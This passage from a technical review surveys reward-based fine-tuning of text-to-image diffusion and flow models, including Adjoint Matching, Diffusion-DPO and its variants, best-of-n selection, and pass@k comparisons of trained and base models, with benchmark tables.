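### Aiming for the KL-regularised optimum

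ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp maximize the reward and rely on early stopping. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) instead targets the distribution $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, which is the optimum under a KL penalty.

Penalising each denoising step is not enough to reach the optimum, because the penalty compares paths that begin at the same starting noise, and training can't change how often each starting noise occurs. Training can only reweight the images reachable from each one. In the earlier example, the base model centres its subject in 10% of pictures and the optimum at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 45%. If half of all starting noises lead to a centred picture with probability 0.2 and the other half never do, reweighting raises 0.2 to 0.65 in the first half and leaves the second half at zero, for an average of about 32%. With a deterministic sampler, each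 starting noise leads to exactly one image, so there is nothing to reweight.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias by adding so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. For a flow-matching model with $t=1$ as noise, the required amount is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}} .$$

This is Flow-GRPO's formula with $a=\sqrt2$, about twice the strength Flow-GRPO uses. This "memoryless" schedule is provably the only one that makes a model draw from $p^*$ under any sampler after training, including the fast deterministic one.

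Adjoint Matching then works as follows:

1. Generate an image with the memoryless sampler and store every noisy image $x_t$.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished image, $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)/\alpha$, and carry it back toward the noise through the frozen reference model:
$$g_{t+h} = g_t - h\,\Big(\nabla_{x_t}\Big[2v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)+\frac{x_t}{1-t}\Big]\Big)^{\top} g_t .$$
3. At each stored $x_t$, train the velocity toward
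$$v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - \frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t ,$$
with a squared error weighted in proportion to $(1-t)/t$.

Sampling subtracts the velocity, so subtracting $g_t$ from the target moves the image toward a higher reward. Where the reward is flat, the target is the reference velocity. Training handles each step separately, so memory use doesn't grow with a chain of activations.

In step 2, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues simplify the exact gradient by dropping the terms that involve the learned change in velocity, because these average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the result as a surrogate that generally differs from the true gradient but has the same optimum and takes less computation.

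Each method was used to train a flow-matching model on ImageReward for roughly the same time. Diversity in the table is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured by a perceptual network.

| Training | CLIP similarity | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
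| DRaFT, last 40 steps | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, $1/\alpha = 1{,}000$ | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, $1/\alpha = 12{,}500$ | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching gives the best trade-off here, though it too loses between a quarter and a third of the diversity. The theory doesn't fully explain why the rest remains. At $1/\alpha = 1{,}000$, an advantage of only 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies an image's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a model at the true optimum would produce hardly any variety. The models presumably kept some because training ended long before they reached that optimum.

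### Adjoint matching without a reward gradient

Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, a slow noisy sampler and a backward sweep for every image. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) removes all three requirements. Under $p^*$, the reward changes which finished images are likely, but not how a given finished image turns into noise, so one can generate an image with any fast sampler and add noise to it directly, as in pretraining.

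They replace the reward gradient with the same identity that underlies the policy gradient, so the method needs only the reward's value. For a noised image $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the training target becomes

$$\hat v = v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) + A\,\big[(\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big] .$$

Here $A$ is the same group advantage as in Flow-GRPO, except that the standard deviation is computed over the whole batch. The expression in brackets points from the model's current velocity to the one that leads to this image. An above-average image ($A>0$) moves the target in that direction, a below-average one moves it in the opposite direction, and an average one leaves the target equal to the reference velocity. Training uses each image with eight different draws of noise.

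The derivation leaves out a term that penalises drift from the reference model along the path, because every estimate of it either was too noisy or required a backward sweep. The method therefore only approximates the KL-regularised optimum. Its result matches that optimum when the reward is weak but may diverge from it when the reward is strong.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Bergmeister and colleagues' method matched Flow-GRPO's best GenEval score of 0.95 in about one-fiftieth of the training steps, with similar compute per step, and reached 0.97 after 270 steps. Its PickScore was 23.67, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. Bergmeister and colleagues report no reward hacking, but their spelling results give some reason for doubt. The model trained for spelling got 97% of the text right by the reward's measure, while its ImageReward on unrelated prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Flow-GRPO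 reached 92% and scored 0.95 on ImageReward.

### One loss for both families

That a gradient-based method could turn into a sample-based one suggests that the two families are closely related. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that DDPO, Flow-GRPO, ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching, among others, all minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\|s_\theta - (s_{\text{ref}} + \Psi_t)\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\|s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\|^2\Big)\Big] .$$

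In this formula, $s$ is the statistical "score", the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and not a rating. It equals the predicted noise times a negative factor that depends on the step. Every method trains the model toward the reference score plus a guidance term $\Psi_t$. The formula's last term, which some methods leave out, keeps the model near its previous version $s_{\text{old}}$.

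The ideal guidance is $\nabla V_t(x_t)/\alpha$, where the value $V_t(x_t)$ summarises the rewards that the noisy image $x_t$ can still lead to. Nobody can compute it exactly, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

Gradient-based methods commonly take the reward's gradient at a one-step prediction of the clean image. A single image gives a full update direction, so the estimate has little random error. But at a noisy step, the prediction is a blurry average of many possible images, and the reward's gradient at that average can differ greatly from its average gradient over those images. The estimate is then biased, and more samples don't remove the bias. Backpropagating through all the sampling steps would avoid it but bring back the exploding gradients.

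Sample-based methods use the policy gradient estimate, which is correct on average at every step. Its random error grows toward the end of sampling, because estimating a slope from random changes requires dividing by their size, and the changes are small in the late steps.

Lee and colleagues found that existing methods already compensate for these weaknesses, often implicitly. Many gradient-based methods give little weight to the noisy early steps, and improved sample-based methods give little weight to the last steps. Reducing the weight limits the effect of poor estimates but also wastes those steps. Lee and colleagues redesigned the methods to improve the estimates instead.

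For GenEval, they started from TempFlow-GRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO that estimates each step's effect by branching into several images there. They moved most of the branches to the early steps, which determine the number and position of objects. The resulting model scored 0.97 on GenEval with about one-fifth of the baseline's estimated training compute. They read the baseline's progress off a published graph instead of rerunning it, so the saving is approximate and it is unknown which model drifted further from its reference.

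Lee and colleagues changed the gradient-based methods by taking the derivative at the finished image and giving the early steps more weight. The reward rose faster on prompts that tested both looks and content. The older designs had seemed adequate partly because their tests mostly rewarded looks, which depend less on the early steps. Lee and colleagues note that these changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

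### Which family to use

If the reward has no gradient, only sample-based methods work. For preference models and aesthetics predictors, training with the gradient usually saves much compute. A developer with a few GPUs and a differentiable score should try ReFL or DRaFT-LV first. If the goal concerns layout, they should also train earlier denoising steps, as DRTune does.

Some non-differentiable rewards have differentiable substitutes. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form, and used an object detector's confidence to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. But training on a substitute may not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with seven gradient-based methods, its overall GenEval score rose from 63% to at most 70%, and its counting score from 70% to at most 75%. Flow-GRPO,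 which can train directly on GenEval's checker, had raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score from 63% to 95%. The base models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in rewards.

The developer's trust in the reward also matters, because the gradient pushes the generator directly toward whatever the reward network responds to. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding a generator when its pictures of mice, dogs and bears were classified as cats. The generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, which was enough for the classifier to label them as cats. Training with a policy gradient can find such loopholes too, but it needs many more images to do so, which gives the developer more time to notice.

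McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, argue that the random noise in each policy-gradient update makes style and other unrewarded qualities drift. Their method, a compromise for rewards without a gradient, generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise, subtracts one from the other, and multiplies the result by the difference in reward. The product always points toward the better image, and training shifts every generation step of both images in that direction. The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached higher rewards with fewer artefacts.

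## Training on preference pairs or selected images

The methods in the last two sections keep generating new images during training, which takes a large share of their compute. A developer can instead collect images and judgements once and train on this fixed set, which is called offline training. But the model then gets no feedback on the images it learns to make during training.

### Imitating good images

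The simplest offline method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on images that people liked, using the ordinary denoising loss. This moves the model's output toward the quality of those images, which can be lower than what the model already produces. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, fine-tuned two generators on the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic v2. The HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 3.71 to 4.73, but that of SDXL, a larger successor, fell from 6.66 to 6.01. According to *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), the quality of the dataset's images falls between that of the two generators, which would explain both results.

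Selection treats every chosen image alike. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, gave better images more weight instead:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 27,528 images for about 2,700 simple prompts that specified a number, a colour, a background or a combination, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest".
2. People marked each image as a good or bad match to its prompt. They accepted 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% of those for counting prompts.
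3. A small network learned to predict these labels from CLIP's vectors. It also had to pick the true prompt out of a set of altered ones, which made it more accurate on new prompts.
4. The generator then trained on the images, weighted by the network's score $r$.

The loss in the last step is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] ,$$

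where the denoising error stands in for $-\log p_\theta$. The second term is the pretraining loss on web images, which keeps the model from overfitting to its own output.

Nine raters per comparison then judged sets of images for 120 prompts, half of which involved objects missing from the labelled data. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters found that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. The paper reports an improvement of up to 47%, which appears to be the fine-tuned model's lead over the original by this count. The original was slightly ahead on image quality, winning 15% of comparisons to the fine-tuned model's 10%. Some of the fine-tuned model's images had oversaturated colours or duplicated objects, and its images for the same prompt were sometimes more alike than the original's.

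The additional training images turned out to matter a great deal. In the table, a lower Fréchet inception distance is better.

| Images used in fine-tuning | Fréchet inception distance | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus 16,000 unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus 625,000 attractive web images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

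The added images undid more than three-quarters of the damage without lowering the reward. A developer who fine-tunes on a small labelled set should therefore mix in other images.

### What fixed data costs

Reward-weighted training has a limited reach. If the model fitted the weighted images perfectly and there were no web images, its distribution would be

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,r(x) .$$

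If the base model centres its subject in 10% of images, and the network scores centred images 0.8 and cropped ones 0.4, weighting images by score raises the share of centred ones only to $0.08/(0.08+0.36)$, or about 18%. A developer can make the weights favour high-scoring images more strongly, but an image missing from the fixed set still gets no weight. In reinforcement learning, the improved model makes the next batch of images, so each round can build on the last.

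Fan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in their DPOK paper. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using ImageReward scores, separately for each of four prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit". The supervised model learned from 20,000 images that the base model had made in advance, while the reinforcement-learning model generated the same number during training. Both methods included a penalty for departing from the base model.

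The model trained with reinforcement learning reached higher ImageReward scores than the supervised model. The supervised model often made oversaturated images, and its aesthetics score was lower than the reinforcement learning model's and sometimes lower than the base model's. Eight raters comparing sets of four images also preferred the reinforcement learning model's images for both prompt match and image quality.

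The penalty worked less well with fixed data. On the rabbit prompt, it improved the supervised model's aesthetics score but reduced its ImageReward, while reinforcement learning with a penalty scored well on both. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that supervised training computes the penalty only on stored images, so it can miss changes in what the model now generates.

Four short prompts are a narrow test. Fixed data may not explain the whole gap, because reward-weighted regression used new images in every round and still performed worse than DDPO. Learning too little from bad images may also contribute, and preference pairs include bad images as well as good ones.

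### Deriving a loss for pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators in 2023 under the name Diffusion-DPO. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation, which begins with the KL-regularised optimum $p^* = p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}/Z$. Solving this for the reward gives

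$$r(x,c) = \alpha\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \alpha\log Z(c) .$$

Any generator is therefore optimal for some reward, and one can calculate that reward from the generator's own probabilities. DPO puts the model in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ and inserts the resulting reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters there, so the unknown $\log Z(c)$ cancels:

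$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right) .$$

A language model can compute these probabilities, but a diffusion model can't. Diffusion-DPO gets around this in three steps:

1. It replaces the probability of the finished image with that of a whole path from noise to image. The log-ratio then becomes a sum over denoising steps.
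2. The dataset contains no paths, only finished images. The method therefore adds noise to each image, as in pretraining, and treats the noisy versions as the path.
3. It draws one noise level at random instead of summing over all of them. By Jensen's inequality, moving this average outside $-\log\sigma$ can only raise the loss, so training minimises an upper bound.

What remains at each noise level is a comparison of squared errors. Let

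$$\Delta(x) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

be the amount by which the trained model's error on an image exceeds the reference model's. The final loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)]\big) ,$$

where $\kappa$ combines $\alpha$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Most implementations treat it as a constant. In words, training should lower the error on the preferred image, relative to the reference model, more than it lowers the error on the rejected one.

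The two models are identical at the start, so both differences are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\kappa = 2{,}500$ and training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.0002 and raises the error on the rejected one by the same amount. The argument of $\sigma$ is then $2{,}500 \times 0.0004 = 1$, and the loss falls to 0.31.

Li, Xu and colleagues derive the same loss for flow-matching models, with velocity errors in place of noise errors. The derivation needs random steps, so they use the same kind of noisy sampler as Flow-GRPO. They also show that each update is the supervised fine-tuning update for the preferred image minus the one for the rejected image, both multiplied by the weight $\kappa\,\sigma(\kappa[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)])$. This weight shrinks as the model learns to tell the two images apart.

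### Diffusion-DPO in practice

The standard experiment trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 updates with 2,048 pairs each. One update of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 183 seconds on one A100 GPU, so all 2,000 would take about 100 hours. The learning rate was only $10^{-8}$ because the large $\kappa$ also multiplies the size of each update.

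On the same prompts, the model trained with Diffusion-DPO beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 76% of the time when scored automatically by PickScore, 70% by HPS v2 and 64% by ImageReward. On SDXL, Li, Xu and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO raised the HPSv3 score from 6.66 to 7.16, using the same dataset whose preferred images had made the model worse under supervised fine-tuning. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the pairwise loss can use the difference between two images even when both are worse than what the model already makes.

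### Single labels and intermediate steps

Many services collect likes and dislikes for individual images, not comparisons. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted the loss to such labels and called the method Diffusion-KTO. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the notation above, the method maximises

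$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma\big(w(x)\,[-\kappa\Delta(x) - q]\big) ,$$

where $w(x)$ is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one. The reference point $q$ estimates how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, using unrelated images in the batch. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest near zero and flat at both ends, so images far from the reference point have little influence. In a small two-dimensional experiment, a curve like DPO's, which never flattens for bad examples, avoided them so strongly that the model also moved away from the good ones.

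The main Diffusion-KTO experiment used individual images from the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. An image that had won at least one comparison counted as liked, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons, to supervised fine-tuning in 72%, and to the published Diffusion-DPO model in 69%. These figures come from only 300 responses in total. In later tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, Diffusion-KTO and supervised fine-tuning had similar automated scores. Because the labels came from comparisons, the study does not show how well the method works with real likes, which users may give for many reasons.

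Another limitation of Diffusion-DPO is that it applies one label to every noise level, although the preferred image may have a worse layout and win because of its detail. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced SPO, which compares images at each denoising step. SPO first adapts PickScore to judge noisy images by training it on human-labelled pairs with the same noise added to both images. During training, the generator produces several candidates for the next denoising step, and the adapted PickScore selects the best and worst as a new pair. The candidates differ only in that step, so the label is more specific. But SPO has to generate images during training and relies on a reward model, so it loses two advantages of offline training.

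### Pairs that go out of date

Preference pairs become less useful as generators improve. According to *FestDPO*, the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of SDXL. Training on such pairs teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that separate preferred images from rejected ones, but current models already rarely make those mistakes.

Li, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on a high-quality part of HPDv3, which includes images from that model and from FLUX.1-dev. Their version of DPO scored higher than the original model and plain Diffusion-DPO on HPSv3, but HPSv3 is a reward model trained on the same dataset, so human raters would have provided a more independent test.

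Training on newer pairs doesn't always produce a large gain either. Fu and colleagues collected about 33,000 preference pairs for Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Plain DPO raised its HPS v2 score only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, and its GenEval score fell from 0.89 to 0.88.

### A reference model that never moves

Diffusion-DPO measures all progress against a frozen copy of the base model. Kang and colleagues observed that the trained model stays close to this copy and often makes only subtly different images. Two attempts to move the model further from the copy lowered its ImageReward score from 0.32. The score fell to −0.39 with a learning rate five times as high, and to 0.23 with $\kappa$'s main factor cut from 5,000 to 1,000.

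Kang and colleagues instead replaced the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, for example every 32 updates. Without a limit, both models drifted from the base model and image quality collapsed. They therefore estimated the KL divergence between the reference and the base model, and stopped updating the reference when it exceeded a threshold. This raised ImageReward to 0.58. Giving more weight to the early, noisy steps raised it further to 0.65, although the same change lowered the score when used alone. Averaged over five automated scores, the full method beat Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 61% on SDXL.

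Linear-DPO moves the reference gradually. After each update, it becomes

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta ,$$

with $\gamma = 0.995$ as the best value. Faster updates, with $\gamma = 0.99$ or lower, did worse than a fixed reference. The method also replaces the shrinking weight on each pair with a straight line that never drops below 0.01, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly continue to contribute. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the HPSv3 score was 5.25, compared with 4.38 for Diffusion-DPO, but on SDXL both methods scored 7.16.

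Updating the reference model during training weakens the original safeguard, because the loss no longer measures distance from the base model. Kang and colleagues' threshold restores a limit, while Linear-DPO relies on the developer to stop training in time.

### A falling loss with a worse preferred image

The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can fall even as the model gets worse at both images. For example, if the error rises by 0.0004 on the preferred image and by 0.0012 on the rejected one, then with $\kappa = 2{,}500$ the argument of $\sigma$ is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

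Fu and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. The gap widened as intended, but both errors rose, and the images developed saturated colours and texture artefacts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where DPO can drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer toward zero.

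The remedy in *Diffusion-SDPO* is to limit the rejected image's influence. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, and multiply the second by a factor $\lambda$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $-(g_w - \lambda g_l)$ changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\big) .$$

This is at most zero if $\lambda \le \|g_w\|^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. If the dot product is zero or negative, raising the error on the rejected image doesn't raise it on the preferred one, and $\lambda$ stays at 1. Fu and colleagues compute the gradients with respect to the network's output instead of all its weights, which adds almost no time. Because this is an approximation, they multiply the limit by $1-\mu$, with $\mu = 0.9$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL.

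| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the limit helps a lot, but the result is about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense, since a $\mu$ of 0.9 removes much of the rejected image's influence. On SDXL, where imitation hurts results, the rejected images are more useful and the limit adds less.

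*Diffusion-RainbowPA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes six changes to DPO. One adds a term resembling supervised fine-tuning. Another replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the trained model and the reference model with the average of the two. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025) had found, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, that the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best trade-off between alignment and variety of the divergences they tested.

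### When to train offline

Offline training makes most sense when a developer has many human judgements but no reward model that captures them well. DPO suits judgements that compare images, and Diffusion-KTO suits separate likes and dislikes. Offline training also helps when compute is limited. Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, cite the heavy computation reinforcement learning requires as DPO's main motivation. Offline training saves the most compute when images are slow to generate. Training with a reward gradient can also take little compute, so a developer who trusts a differentiable reward gains less from training offline.

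Before choosing a loss, developers can have people compare the dataset's preferred images with the base model's own images for the same prompts. If people clearly prefer the dataset's images, supervised fine-tuning is a strong and simple starting point. If they prefer the base model's images, imitating the dataset will probably make the model worse, but DPO may still help, preferably with new pairs generated by the model itself. During training, developers should plot the error on held-out preferred images separately from the loss. If this error starts to rise, they should stop training or limit the rejected image's influence.

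Reinforcement learning is the better choice for goals that a program can check, such as the number of objects, if the developer can afford it, because the program can grade every new image. The two approaches also work in sequence. Wu, Si and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as the usual first stage, after which reinforcement learning starts from a model that already produces some images worth rewarding.

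## Testing whether choosing among samples would do as well

A developer can use a reward without training the model by spending more compute on each request, for example by generating several images and keeping the one that scores highest. This works even with closed models that outsiders can't fine-tune. It can also test what training adds. If a handful of base-model images usually includes a correct one, training mainly saves the work of generating and checking the others.

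### Best-of-n selection

The simplest method, best-of-n, generates $n$ images from different starting noises, scores them and returns the best. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, but the time needed grows with $n$. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured 1.75 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an A100 GPU, plus 0.04 seconds for a vision-language model to check it. At $n = 16$, a prompt takes 28.7 seconds, 16.4 times as long as generating one image without the check.

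Selection also moves the output distribution away from the base model's, by an amount that depends on $n$. Rank every image the base model could make for a prompt from worst to best, as a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and suppose there are no ties. A random image has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

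For $n = 8$ this is $2.08 - 0.875$, or about 1.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and for $n = 128$ it is about 3.9. Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close when the model rarely produces the same outcome twice, but it can be far too high when there are only a few possible outcomes. The base model from the earlier example centres its subject in 10% of pictures. If the reward is 1 for centred and 0 for cropped, best-of-8 fails only when all eight pictures are cropped, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$. The divergence is only 0.67 nats, compared with the formula's 1.2.

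Choosing the best of $n$ samples can make an image at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model, which also limits the damage from a faulty reward. If the base model produces a defect once in a thousand images and the reward wrongly scores it highest, the defect appears in at most 0.8% of best-of-8 outputs. In the earlier calculation, training to the optimum at $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the same defect to 96%.

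### Searching the noise and steering the sampler

Best-of-n tries starting noises at random. If the reward has a gradient, one can improve the noise directly. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, repeat the update

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\epsilon\Big[K(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(\epsilon,c),c\big)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the frozen generator, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda_i$ the weight of each reward. They combine CLIP similarity, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, so that no single reward's errors dominate. The term $K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\epsilon\| - \|\epsilon\|^2/2$, with $d$ the number of noise values, is largest when the noise has a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is typical of Gaussian noise. Without it, the noise could drift to values that the generator never met in training.

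Earlier versions of this idea backpropagated through a long sampling chain and took 10 to 40 minutes per image. Eyring and colleagues use generators compressed to a single denoising step. This avoids exploding gradients, and 50 updates take 20 to 50 seconds.

Other methods intervene while the image forms. Feynman-Kac steering denoises several images in parallel, scores them partway and replaces weak candidates with copies of promising ones. Tree searches drop poor candidates or go back and branch again. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared plain best-of-n with two tree searches and a search for better noise near the best found so far, giving each method 300 seconds per prompt. Best-of-n beat the others on all nine combinations of three generators and three benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had counted only denoising steps, leaving out the time that guided methods spend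 on scoring.

Rawal and colleagues then improved best-of-n by generating many quick drafts, with fewer steps and skipped layers, and finishing only the best. This raised FLUX.1-dev's score on GenAI-Bench, averaged over all time budgets, from 0.60 to 0.68.

Checking each requirement separately helps with long prompts. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) splits the prompt into requirements and tests the image against each one. It then edits the image if the fault is local and usually starts again if the layout is wrong. With the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B on GenEval2, a single image scored 34.2%, best-of-32 scored 41.6%, and *EPIC* scored 71.5% with an average of 13.6 runs of the generator or editor. A poor result from best-of-n therefore doesn't prove that the weights have to change.

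### What one trained image is worth

To compare training with selection, one can ask how often the base model produces at least one correct image in $k$ attempts. This probability is pass@k. If $m$ of $n$ sampled images are correct, an unbiased estimate for a prompt is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ images drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 5 correct images out of 32, for example, pass@1 is 16% and pass@8 is 79%. Pass@k is the success rate with a perfect picker, so best-of-k can't exceed it.

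In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) applied this measure to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training. They used the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which are in the Flow-GRPO training set, and generated 32 images per prompt with each model from the same starting noises. Their rule is slightly stricter than GenEval's because it requires exactly the requested number of every object.

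In the table, $k^*$ is the smallest number of base images whose pass@k matches the success rate of one trained image.

| Skill | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Trained pass@1 | Trained pass@32 | $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
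| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | over 128 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

For the first four skills, one image from the trained model is as likely to succeed as at least one of 4 to 10 images from the base model, and pass@32 hardly changes. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, because the model now does reliably what it already did sometimes. They use the term unlocking for position prompts, where success rises from 16% to 94% and even 128 base images per prompt give a pass@k of only 0.89. Matching colours to objects shows some sharpening and some unlocking. The overall figure of 31 doesn't match the result for any of the six skills.

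The position row also shows that failures cluster by prompt. The base model never succeeded on 31 of the 100 prompts, so its pass@32 was 69%. On the other 69 prompts, 23% of its images succeeded. If every position prompt had the same 16% chance of success, 32 attempts would all fail with probability $0.84^{32} \approx 0.4\%$, and pass@32 would be about 99.6%. A developer therefore can't use the average success rate to predict how well selection will work, and has to sample each prompt repeatedly.

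The trained model solves those 31 prompts in 93% of its images. Its success rate on position prompts hardly depends on how well the base model did. On the other skills, its success rate rises from 31% on prompts the base model never solved to 97% on prompts the base model solved more than half the time. The base model can often draw the objects. For "a dog right of a tie", it drew both in 30 of 32 images but never in the requested arrangement, usually because the dog was wearing the tie.

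A prompt labeled "never solved" had no successes in 32 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 images per prompt, the base model solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once. On the other 11, the trained model succeeded in 92% of its images.

### Why the same training had two effects

Zhang and Liu attribute sharpening to how Flow-GRPO compares images within a group generated for one prompt. It makes the better images in the group more likely, so the model can learn only what distinguishes them from the others. If 1% of images succeed, 79% of groups of 24 contain no success. The model can still learn from such a group to draw both objects, because the reward gives partial credit for that, but the group contains no example of the right arrangement. The model also can't search more widely, because the developer fixes the amount of noise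 in each step.

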